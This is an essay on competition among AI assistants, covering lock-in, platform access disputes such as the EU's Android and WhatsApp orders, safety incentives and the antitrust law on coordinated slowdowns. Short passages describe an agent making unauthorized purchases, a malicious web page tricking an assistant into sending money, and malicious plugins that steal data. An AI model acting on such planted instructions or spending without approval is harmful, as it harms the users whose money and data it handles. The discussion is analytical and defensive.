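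The risk to other chipmakers is greater. Hugging Face maintains software that helps developers run the same model on different companies' chips, much as Netscape's browser was supposed to let the same application run on different operating systems. Nvidia could keep its promise not to require its own chips and still put less effort into making models work well on AMD's or Google's. Katz and Rogerson had a similar worry in 2009, when Microsoft owned the browser that was meant to make people less dependent on Windows. If rival chips became harder to use, a newcomer would have fewer places to get computing power, even if it could download any model.

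### Has model scarcity replaced the applications barrier?

For a company that wants to match the leading assistants on difficult work, the barrier to entry has mostly moved from applications to the model. Such a company would spend perhaps a hundred times as much on its model as on connecting plugins. But whether the barrier has moved depends on how the company gets the model.

| Source of the model | Main cost | Who could get in the way |
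|---|---|---|
| Training its own | Billions of dollars a year for research and chips | Investors and chip suppliers |
| Renting one | A fee for each use | The supplier, which may sell a competing assistant |
| Running an open-weight model | Computing power, and some months' delay in quality | Nobody can withdraw the current version, but the developer may not publish the next one |

When models are scarce, a company that rents one has to win over users and plugin developers while also staying on good terms with the competitor that supplies it. If the company can't rely on any supplier, it has to build both a model and an assistant, which is much harder than building either one. Barnett describes the harm to Netscape in similar terms, since Netscape had no operating system of its own.

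The two barriers also protect different companies. The applications barrier protected Windows from everyone, including IBM. The cost of a frontier model protects OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from smaller companies, but not from one another. A leader's advantage can still grow, because more users bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and a better model. But a rival with money from another business can keep up, as Google did with its profits from search.

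If open-weight models caught up completely, a newcomer could have an excellent model for the cost of running it. The leading assistants would then need another way to keep their users, and being the assistant that answers when people press a button on their phones would help a great deal.

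## Can phone makers and other platforms shut a rival assistant out?

A phone maker can hardly stop people from installing ChatGPT or Claude, but it can make a rival assistant slower to open and block it from doing some things the phone maker's own assistant can do. These limits matter little for a chatbot that answers questions, but a great deal for an agent that carries out tasks. In 2026 European regulators ordered Google and Meta to give rival assistants access, and both companies have appealed. Rivals get less help from US law. In all these disputes the assistant is the newcomer, as Netscape was in United States v. Microsoft.

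### What an assistant needs

Suppose someone driving home asks an assistant to tell Ana they'll be late and to order the usual pizza. The assistant has to hear its name while the screen is off, work out which Ana the driver means, send the message, and order the pizza in a delivery app while the phone keeps showing the map. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the order to Google, reports that many of the Android features used for such tasks are available almost exclusively to Google's own assistant, Gemini.

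| What the assistant needs | What the user can then do | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| A wake word or button | Start the assistant while driving or cooking | The operating system's owner |
| Screen content and app data | Get a flight number from an email when someone asks for it in a message | The operating system's owner and the apps that hold the data |
| Control of other apps | Have the assistant order groceries in the supermarket's app | The operating system's owner and the app's developer |
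| Background running | Do something else while the assistant finishes | The operating system's owner |
| Access to a messaging service | Chat with the assistant without installing another app | The messaging service |
| Logins to websites | Let the assistant buy things through an existing account | The website, which can block the assistant even if the user has shared a password |
| Default placement | Use the assistant without looking for it | The phone maker, often under a contract with the operating system's owner |

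A rival needs nearly all of these at once. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Android order, argues that a gap at any stage would make fair competition with Gemini unrealistic. If a task has four stages and a rival completes each one 90% as often as Gemini does, it finishes only about 66% as many tasks, and users will probably think it is the worse assistant.

The phone is a bottleneck because people seldom carry two. They can install several assistants, but Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that all of them have to reach the user through the same device. Computers are more open. A program on a Windows PC or a Mac can usually read the user's files and, with permission, control other programs, so Microsoft or Apple is much less of a threat to a coding agent there than the owner of a phone system is to a personal agent.

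### Why the owner might object

An assistant that works equally well on every phone makes it easier to change phones. The user signs in on the new one and finds the same memory, habits and errands in progress. Pascarella and Hasskamp (2026), in *Apple, AI, and the Fight to Control Consumer Choice*, compare this with the threat that Navigator and Java posed to Windows. Their economics is sound, although both are lawyers and their series is partly a guide for companies that want to sue. If changing phones costs an iPhone owner $300 in money and trouble, Apple can charge up to $300 more than the maker of an equally good phone before that owner leaves. If an assistant cuts that cost to $100, Apple can charge only $100 more.

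The owner also has a reason to let rival assistants in, since buyers value a phone more if it runs good ones. Apple added ChatGPT to the iPhone when its own assistant, Siri, was weak. A company with a good assistant of its own, such as Google, has a stronger reason to shut rivals out.

### X Corp. v. Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp. and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X Corp. runs the social network X, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok assistant. They objected to Apple building ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, where Siri could pass questions to it. Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) describes the suit as alleging a conspiracy to monopolize both smartphones and AI chatbots.

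According to the complaint, Apple and OpenAI were protecting each other's monopolies. Apple feared that a powerful assistant available on any phone would make the iPhone less important, so it gave the leading chatbot a place in the iPhone that no rival had. OpenAI also got questions from iPhone users that could help it improve ChatGPT. The plaintiffs also accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. Their theory relies on the court's reasoning in Microsoft about the value of default placement and on the rule that a monopolist may not suppress a nascent threat.

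Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive. This is a serious defense, because most of the distribution deals that caused Microsoft legal trouble restricted what its partners could do with Netscape. iPhone owners could also install Grok at any time. But a contract that lets Apple add other chatbots to Siri doesn't help those chatbots if Apple never adds them, and the plaintiffs wanted a court to consider Apple's conduct as well as the contract's terms.

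Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed in late 2025. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so his ruling is little evidence of who would have won.

No court is now likely to decide the claims against Apple. On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to dismiss them. The filing gave no settlement terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. The monopolization claims against OpenAI remain. OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that it might undermine those claims, and the judge ordered Apple and the plaintiffs to give him a copy to read privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He then decided that the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI and refused to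 let the company see it, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports.

The remaining case resembles *Microsoft* less than the original one did, because OpenAI owns no phone operating system and could not by itself have kept Grok out of Siri.

OpenAI also told the court that the Siri integration had been a disappointment. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) adds that the deal had gone badly enough for OpenAI to consider suing Apple. OpenAI had a motive to play down the deal because it was accused of gaining an unfair advantage from it, but it would be unlikely to consider suing if it were happy with the results. If OpenAI is right, a place inside the operating system is worth much less when the phone maker decides how often people see it. That weakens the claim that the deal entrenched ChatGPT,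 and it supports the broader worry that Apple can determine whether an assistant succeeds on the iPhone.

### The Google search remedy

A second US case has already led to rules on placement. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Pascarella and Hasskamp note that he applied *Microsoft* directly to these agreements.

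His remedy, a year later, also covers AI products, to keep Google from winning the market for assistants with the same kind of contract. He had heard testimony from Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at the AI search company Perplexity, that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity's assistant the default on a new phone but could not get out of its obligations to Google.

The judgment bars Google from making exclusive deals for the Gemini app, Search or its Chrome browser. Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main app store, and it can't forbid the phone maker from installing a rival assistant alongside it. These terms closely resemble the parts of the 2002 decree that protected PC makers from Microsoft.

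Google may still pay for placement, though a default deal can last no more than a year. Suppose Google earns $10 a year from each person who keeps the default assistant, and a newcomer would earn $4. Google can outbid the newcomer every year without asking for exclusivity. But a phone maker can now take Google's money and also install the newcomer's assistant, which Motorola's contract seems to have made difficult.

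Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. A chatbot that searches the web gives better answers with a good search index, which few companies have. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced a similar duty in Europe, where companies that offer chatbots with search functions will be able to buy anonymized data from Google from January 2027.

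Google answers that people choose its search engine because it is the best, that AI has made the market more competitive than ever, and that sharing data would put users' privacy at risk. It appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department, which had wanted tougher terms, appealed too. The remedy deals mostly with contracts and data, and even if it survives, it would not give a rival a wake word or the ability to act in other apps.

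### The EU's Android order

The European Union went further on July 16, 2026, when the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants. The order was made under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires openness from the largest platforms. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

Google has to provide the features for free, and they must work as well for rivals as for Gemini. An assistant doesn't have to be the phone's default to use them. Rivals will also be able to carry out tasks in Google's apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, and to use the small AI models that Google already installs on phones. When Google adds something new to one of these features, rivals have to get it at the same time as Gemini.

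Most of this is due by August 1, 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that someone could call one by name for music and another for email. This feature matters because the owner of an Android phone could keep Gemini and still try a new assistant every day.

Microsoft's decree also addressed withheld interfaces, with a similar clause about Windows APIs, but it came only after years of litigation over antitrust violations. The European Commission did not have to show that Google had broken any law. It was specifying how Google must carry out an existing duty, and it says such proceedings can't lead to fines.

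#### Who decides whether an assistant is safe?

Google's main objection is security. It argues that Android is already open and that the order will "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google announced its appeal to the EU's courts on September 29, but an appeal does not by itself suspend the order.

The objection has some force, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps can also read bank statements and send money, and a malicious web page might trick it into doing so. The Commission partly accepted this, and for five of the 11 features Google may require a rival to meet privacy, security and integrity standards first. Google has to publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1, and each application must get an answer within four weeks.

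Wolters Kluwer criticizes this arrangement because the five features are the most valuable ones, letting an assistant see what the user is doing and act on it. Google, or a certifier it approves, will decide whether Google's competitors pass, and some of the conditions are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users, but the order does not make clear how strong the evidence must be. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a platform's owner must not choose who benefits from this part of the law.

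The criticism is convincing about Google's role. Some security test makes sense for software that can spend a person's money, but Google gains whenever a rival fails it. The Microsoft decree had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it let Microsoft screen companies that asked for security-related APIs. A newcomer might lose months to a dispute over whether its assistant was secure enough, and a delay that long would hurt it in a market that changes this fast.

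Openness may also delay new features. Apple said in June 2026 that the DMA was holding up its new AI version of Siri in the EU. The Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Apple has an interest in making the law look burdensome, but giving rivals access does take engineering time, and European users have to wait while companies do the work or argue about it.

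### WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people in Europe could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity's assistant and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. These assistants used an interface that Meta provides so businesses can talk to their customers. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban took effect on January 15 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant in WhatsApp.

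The European Commission opened an investigation. Meta responded in March by letting rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Ribera (2026), who heads EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

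A fee can work like a ban because most people use assistants free of charge. Suppose Meta charged 5 cents per reply and each user got 60 replies a month. An assistant's maker would pay Meta $3 a month for a user who cost $1 to serve in an earlier example. With 10 million users, it would pay $30 million a month, which a startup could hardly recover.

On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Commission rarely uses such interim measures and had last done so in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

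Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach". Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, quotes Meta's complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free a product that European businesses pay for. Meta has also argued that it built the interface for businesses and their customers, and that chatbots would put a heavy load on its systems. The Commission published its full decision on October 20, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots would overload its systems and that rivals did not need WhatsApp. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that represents it.

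European and US law now differ widely on when a company may refuse its rivals access. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for outsiders and previously opened to them. The EU's top court held in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, that such a refusal can be illegal even if rivals could survive without access. A US court would probably start from *Trinko*, which gives a company wide freedom to stop dealing with its competitors.

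Ribera's reasoning about timing resembles the D.C. Circuit's concern for nascent threats. She warned that without an order the market could tip before the investigation ended. The order came less than five months after the ban took effect, whereas the decree against Microsoft came about seven years after the first conduct in dispute.

The argument that rival assistants need WhatsApp is still weaker than the argument that they need Android. Anyone with a phone can install ChatGPT in a minute, and more than a billion people use it. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, distinguishes assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which can reach users in other ways, from small ones such as Luzia and Zapia, which cannot. The order is easiest to justify for the small ones. Meta's complaint about subsidizing OpenAI is fair, but a fee Luzia could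 afford would have addressed it better than a fee that kept everyone out.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Websites can also refuse an assistant. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to ICLE, Amazon alleges that the agent entered customers' accounts and disguised its automated activity as human browsing. The suit relies mainly on computer-fraud law, which doesn't require proof of a monopoly.

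Perplexity answers that Comet does only what its user asks, with the user's own login, and that a store should not choose which tools its customers shop with. Amazon says that an agent should identify itself and respect a store's decision to block it, and that Amazon has to protect its customers' accounts. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore.

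In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store for the time being, reasoning that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves withheld interfaces in a broad sense, but United States v. Microsoft is of little help to Perplexity. Amazon is refusing to deal, which US law mostly allows, and Comet doesn't obviously threaten a monopoly that Amazon is trying to keep.

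Still, the outcome could affect every assistant. The best reason to think that agents remove the applications barrier is that they can use any website. If large sites can block agents even when the user consents, a newcomer would need permission from each of them. Porting would still take little work, but the newcomer would face a new version of the barrier, because a store with limited time for negotiations would sensibly start with the company whose assistant has the most users.

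### Is entry too fast for this to matter?

ICLE, which is generally skeptical of antitrust intervention, thinks regulators are wrongly treating AI like earlier digital markets. It argues that new AI companies keep appearing and attracting investment, and that network effects look weaker than on social networks because one person's assistant doesn't get much better when a stranger starts using it. ICLE also doubts that large technology companies can simply extend their dominance into AI, given the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic. It concedes that regulators may do harm by acting too late, but thinks acting too early may also be harmful.

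This view is well supported for chatbots. Siri has been on every iPhone for years and Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp, yet ChatGPT became the leading chatbot without a phone, browser or messaging service of its own. Judge Mehta cited competition from AI companies as one reason to avoid harsher remedies against Google.

But ChatGPT grew by answering questions, which requires only a screen and an internet connection from the operating system. An agent that carries out tasks needs much more from it. Netscape also grew extremely fast while it depended on Windows only as a place to run, and that growth did not protect it once Microsoft set out to restrict its distribution. So the success of chatbots is weak evidence about what will happen to agents.

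Integration also has benefits. A company that makes both the assistant and the operating system can test them together, save battery power and keep more data on the phone. Users who want this should be able to have it, and the Android order still lets Google build Gemini into Android as deeply as it likes, provided that it offers rivals the same access.

### Platform owners or independent assistants?

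At present, the owners of existing platforms pose a greater risk to a rival assistant than OpenAI does. OpenAI can rank plugins and favor its own editors, which hurts the companies that depend on ChatGPT, but it can't stop anyone from using Claude. Google can keep a rival assistant from detecting its own wake word or acting in other apps on most of the world's phones, and Apple can do the same on the iPhone.

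Google's position is the most worrying because it owns both the leading phone operating system and one of the three leading assistants. Apple's assistant also relies on Google's model, so the built-in assistants on nearly every phone now depend to some degree on Google's AI. Independent assistants such as ChatGPT are the main check on Google's position, so weakening them to prevent lock-in to ChatGPT could leave Google with less competition.

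If a personal agent became so useful that people chose their phones to suit it, its maker could demand better terms from Google and Apple and use its position against smaller assistants. OpenAI's disappointment with Siri suggests that this won't happen soon.

If the order survives and rival assistants gain many users on European Android phones after August 2027, but not on American ones, limited access was holding them back. If they gain no more in Europe than elsewhere, people probably preferred Gemini, or Google's certification process kept the best features out of reach. Figures on how many assistants passed certification, and how long it took, would help distinguish these two explanations.

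## Could lock-in keep a safer model from being adopted?

The D.C. Circuit wrote that the applications barrier protected a dominant operating system "irrespective of quality". If quality includes safety, a safer new AI assistant could lose to a less safe dominant one just because customers find it hard to switch. This is most plausible for personal agents and business systems that are difficult to replace. But weak demand is probably a bigger obstacle to safer models than lock-in. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyer, so many buyers would pass over a safer but less capable assistant even if switching took no money or effort.

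### What makes an assistant safer?

One assistant is safer than another if it takes fewer harmful or unauthorized actions, if people can more easily see and stop what it is doing, and if criminals find it harder to misuse. Buyers can observe only some of this. They will notice if an assistant pays for something they never approved, but serious failures may be too rare for one household to tell which of two products has fewer of them.

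Suppose one agent does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks and a safer rival does so once in 100,000. A household that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure that year with the first agent and a 99% chance with the second. Most households would conclude that both are safe. A company that runs a million tasks would expect about 100 failures from the first and 10 from the second, so it could tell which was safer if it checked the results.

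Oversight is harder for users to judge. They can see whether an agent asks before spending money, but not whether its log of past actions is complete. Honest customers can see almost nothing of a model's resistance to misuse, because they never ask for help with malware, and the people it protects are mostly strangers to them.

The companies' own safety claims help only a little. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that outsiders often cannot reproduce a company's safety results because the company controls access to the model. The company may also negotiate which data and measures an auditor uses and what the auditor may publish. A newcomer with a safer model may therefore have trouble proving that it is safer.

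### Is the obstacle lock-in or weak demand?

Suppose a safer model brings benefits worth 30. Its user receives 5, and the other 25 go to other people, such as those a criminal might have used a less safe model to attack. The safer model is also somewhat worse in other ways, perhaps because it is slower or asks for approval more often. The table shows what a user of the leading model gains or loses by switching to the safer one.

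| | Features worse by 2 | Features worse by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| User's gain before switching costs | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| With a switching cost of 2 | 1, so the user moves | −5, so the user stays |
| With a switching cost of 12 | −9, so the user stays | −15, so the user stays |
| Gain to everyone, even at a switching cost of 12 | 30 − 2 − 12 = 16 | 30 − 8 − 12 = 10 |

In the first column, lock-in keeps the safer model out. The user wants it and would move if the switching cost were 2 instead of 12. In the second column, the user doesn't want it at any switching cost, so making it easier to leave the leader would not help. In both columns, society would be better off if the user moved.

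The second problem needs a different solution, such as making users pay for more of the harm their assistants cause. If that raised a user's own benefit from 5 to 12, the user would gain 4 from the model with features worse by 8, before switching costs. The user would switch if the switching cost were 2, but not if it were 12. Liability and easier switching can therefore work better together than either does alone.

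A private user can switch chatbots in about an hour, so if few people move to a safer one, weak demand is a more likely explanation than lock-in. Lock-in is more likely to affect a company that needs weeks to retest its workflows or a household whose agent pays its bills.

There is no direct evidence that lock-in has kept a safer assistant from being adopted. A convincing example would be a company that compared its current assistant with a rival, judged the rival safer and worth having, and stayed only because switching would take too much money or work. A safer assistant's small market share would not be enough to show lock-in, because buyers might dislike its features or not know that it is safer.

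### How dependence weakens the pressure for real safety

Lock-in could also make the leading assistant less safe. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a supplier decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. A customer, such as a hospital, sees both choices and decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. Openness and monitoring raise the chance that any harm leaves usable evidence. With that evidence, the customer can recover part of its loss and a regulator can penalize the supplier.

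A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less bargaining power, so it recovers less. In the paper's worked example it recovers 1/(1 + *s*) of its loss when there is evidence, where *s* is the switching cost. At *s* = 1 it recovers half, and at *s* = 9 a tenth. As long as some risk of harm remains, two equations determine the outcome:

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × 1/(1 + *s*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)

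*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + *Δ*

Here *m* is the customer's monitoring, and *e* is how far the supplier reduces the chance of harm from its initial 60%. The 0.2 is the minimum openness buyers require, and *Δ* is the strength of audits that the supplier doesn't control. In the first equation, the customer monitors until a little more monitoring would cost more than the customer could expect to recover. In the second, the supplier prevents harm until a little more prevention would cost more than it saved in penalties.

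If *s* rises, the customer monitors less, evidence becomes rarer, and the supplier spends less on prevention. The supplier also never offers more than the minimum openness, because doing so costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the supplier meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

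| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audits *Δ* | Monitoring *m* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 37% |
| Low lock-in, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Low lock-in with audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the customer can leave for free (*s* = 0), the same equations give a 21% chance of harm, so free switching removes less than half of the harm that remains under high lock-in. Audits with a *Δ* of about 0.42 eliminate the harm no matter how locked in the customer is, so the zero in the last row comes entirely from the audits. Auditors would achieve this only if they had real access and were independent of the company they inspected.

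The numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no data on actual suppliers. Its model has only one supplier, so the customer has no safer rival to choose. The model explains how lock-in might make a leading supplier careless, but not how lock-in might keep a better product out. It also leaves out repeated dealings in which a supplier could build a reputation for safety.

The assumption that monitoring only produces evidence is more doubtful. A hospital also monitors a system to catch mistakes before they reach patients, and it might do so more closely if it couldn't switch to another, which would weaken the effect. To test their account, Burnat and Davidson suggest checking whether a supplier's safety paperwork stays the same while the number of incidents rises as customers become more dependent on it.

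### Withdrawing a faulty model

Dependence also makes it costly to withdraw a model after someone finds a dangerous flaw in it. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the model, and each would lose $2,000 a day for the five days it needs to move to another. Switching the model off at once would cost them $100 million. If the flaw does $3 million of damage a day and takes 30 days to repair, leaving the model on during the repair would cost $90 million. The supplier would then have a reasonable argument for keeping a dangerous model running for a month, since doing so would cost $10 million less.

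If every business had already tested a backup and could move in a day, shutting the model off would cost only $20 million, and the supplier could do it immediately. Low switching costs therefore improve safety even if nobody moves to a safer rival.

The supplier's incentives may be worse than they appear from these totals, because its customers would have their service interrupted while strangers might suffer most of the damage. If the damage were $10 million a day, society would lose $300 million by waiting for the repair, but the customers might still ask the supplier to wait.

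Windsurf rushed to find other suppliers after it lost Claude in 2025, which shows the disruption a sudden withdrawal can cause, although safety was not the reason in that case. A supplier can often reduce the disruption by going back to an older version or blocking only the dangerous function, but an older version helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw.

### Would a secure leader be more careful?

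Lock-in may also protect a safer leader from a riskier newcomer. In the reverse of the earlier example, the leader is the safer company and the newcomer has better features. A user who switched would gain 8 in features and lose 5 in safety, for a net gain of 3. That user would switch if the switching cost were 2, but not if it were 12. If the user stays, other people avoid a loss of 25.

Lock-in can also make it worthwhile for a company to delay a release for more testing. Suppose three more months of testing would prevent $500 million of damage to a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. If customers can leave easily and the delay drives away 20% of its business for a year, testing costs $2 billion in lost revenue, so the company skips it. If customers are locked in and the company loses only 2%, testing costs $200 million and is worth doing.

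AI companies describe their own situation in similar terms. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) quotes the essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and agrees with it on this point. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why one company can do little about this alone. Each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

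But a company whose dominance gives it room to be careful may still not bother. After Internet Explorer had beaten Netscape, Microsoft released no major new version for five years, from 2001 to 2006, and the browser became notorious for its security holes. In 2002 Microsoft did halt much of its work on Windows for about two months to train its developers and look for flaws, which a company in a close race might not have dared to do. But it did so only after a series of damaging attacks on its software had publicly embarrassed it.

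Competition probably improves safety most when customers can see the problem. An assistant that makes unauthorized purchases will lose customers if they can easily leave. When customers can't see a harm, or it falls on strangers, a competing company gains little from caution and may lose business if caution delays its product. Lock-in doesn't solve this problem either, because a company whose customers can't easily leave still has little to gain from preventing those harms.

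### Can a gatekeeper keep out malicious plugins?

The company that controls an assistant's plugin directory can protect users by keeping out malicious plugins, which could steal private data or cause the model to send money to a criminal. OpenAI already reviews plugins before publishing them. If 100 submitted plugins are malicious and the review catches 90% of them, users face 10 instead of 100. A large assistant also has an advantage, because one user's complaint can lead the company to block a plugin for everyone who uses the assistant.

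Screening is more limited for plugins than it was for boxed software, because a plugin's server runs on its developer's own computers and the developer can change what the server does after it passes review. The assistant's maker therefore has to keep checking plugins and limit what each one can do.

Screening is a good reason to let a company control its own directory, but not to make it hard for users to leave. It doesn't require one company to dominate the market, since OpenAI and Anthropic can each screen the directories for ChatGPT and Claude and warn each other about criminals. Two separate reviews would cost more than one, but they would also let researchers notice when one company was careless or was rejecting competitors on the pretext of safety. Google's power to certify rival assistants on Android raises the same concern.

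### Should rivals be allowed to slow down together?

If competition makes AI companies hurry, they could agree to slow down, but US antitrust law might forbid it. Felstead, an AI policy fellow who studies antitrust, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement between competitors, but normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

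Safety may not work as a defense even if a court weighs benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against testing the defense in court.

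The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Through an auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test also stops the others |
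| Formal agreement | The companies commit to one another to stop | High, because it limits output |

The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law could deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

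#### The companies' request

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the technology. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Amodei wanted the leading labs to agree, with governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

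AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking exemptions.

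*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had worked on a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in the year. OpenAI's Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

A lawsuit soon followed. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and several executives publicly supporting the same idea may not be enough. Still, the suit shows the legal risk Felstead described is real.

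#### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The administration's suspicion is reasonable, but whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a newcomer is six months behind the leaders. If only the leaders pause for six months, the newcomer catches up, so the pause reduces the leaders' protection from competition. If everyone has to pause, the newcomer stays six months behind. The leaders can then save money on research while they keep collecting subscription fees, and the harder it is for customers to leave, the less the leaders lose by pausing.

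Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A company can benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed, but such motives are a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms.

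According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition among AI companies reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate them. A good argument for this view is that if one company has an accident, customers can go elsewhere, and a government can order a model off the market without stopping every service that uses AI. In March, White House official Ryan Baasch said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Having five labs makes any one of them easier to replace, but it doesn't prevent a race, because each lab still has four competitors to worry about.

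#### How much can the companies do without an exemption?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption for joint safety work but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. Several suggested that companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, which existing procedures allow. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that current law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

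Amodei proposed that leading labs give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The plan doesn't limit any lab's output, so it should carry little antitrust risk. It could also help buyers tell a safer assistant from one that only has better safety documentation, if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

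A binding joint pause is harder to arrange without new law. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term, would be a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also keep less careful companies from getting ahead while the others paused. But Congress would have to base the threshold on the model's danger, because costly requirements for every new model would protect the leading companies even if the models were harmless.

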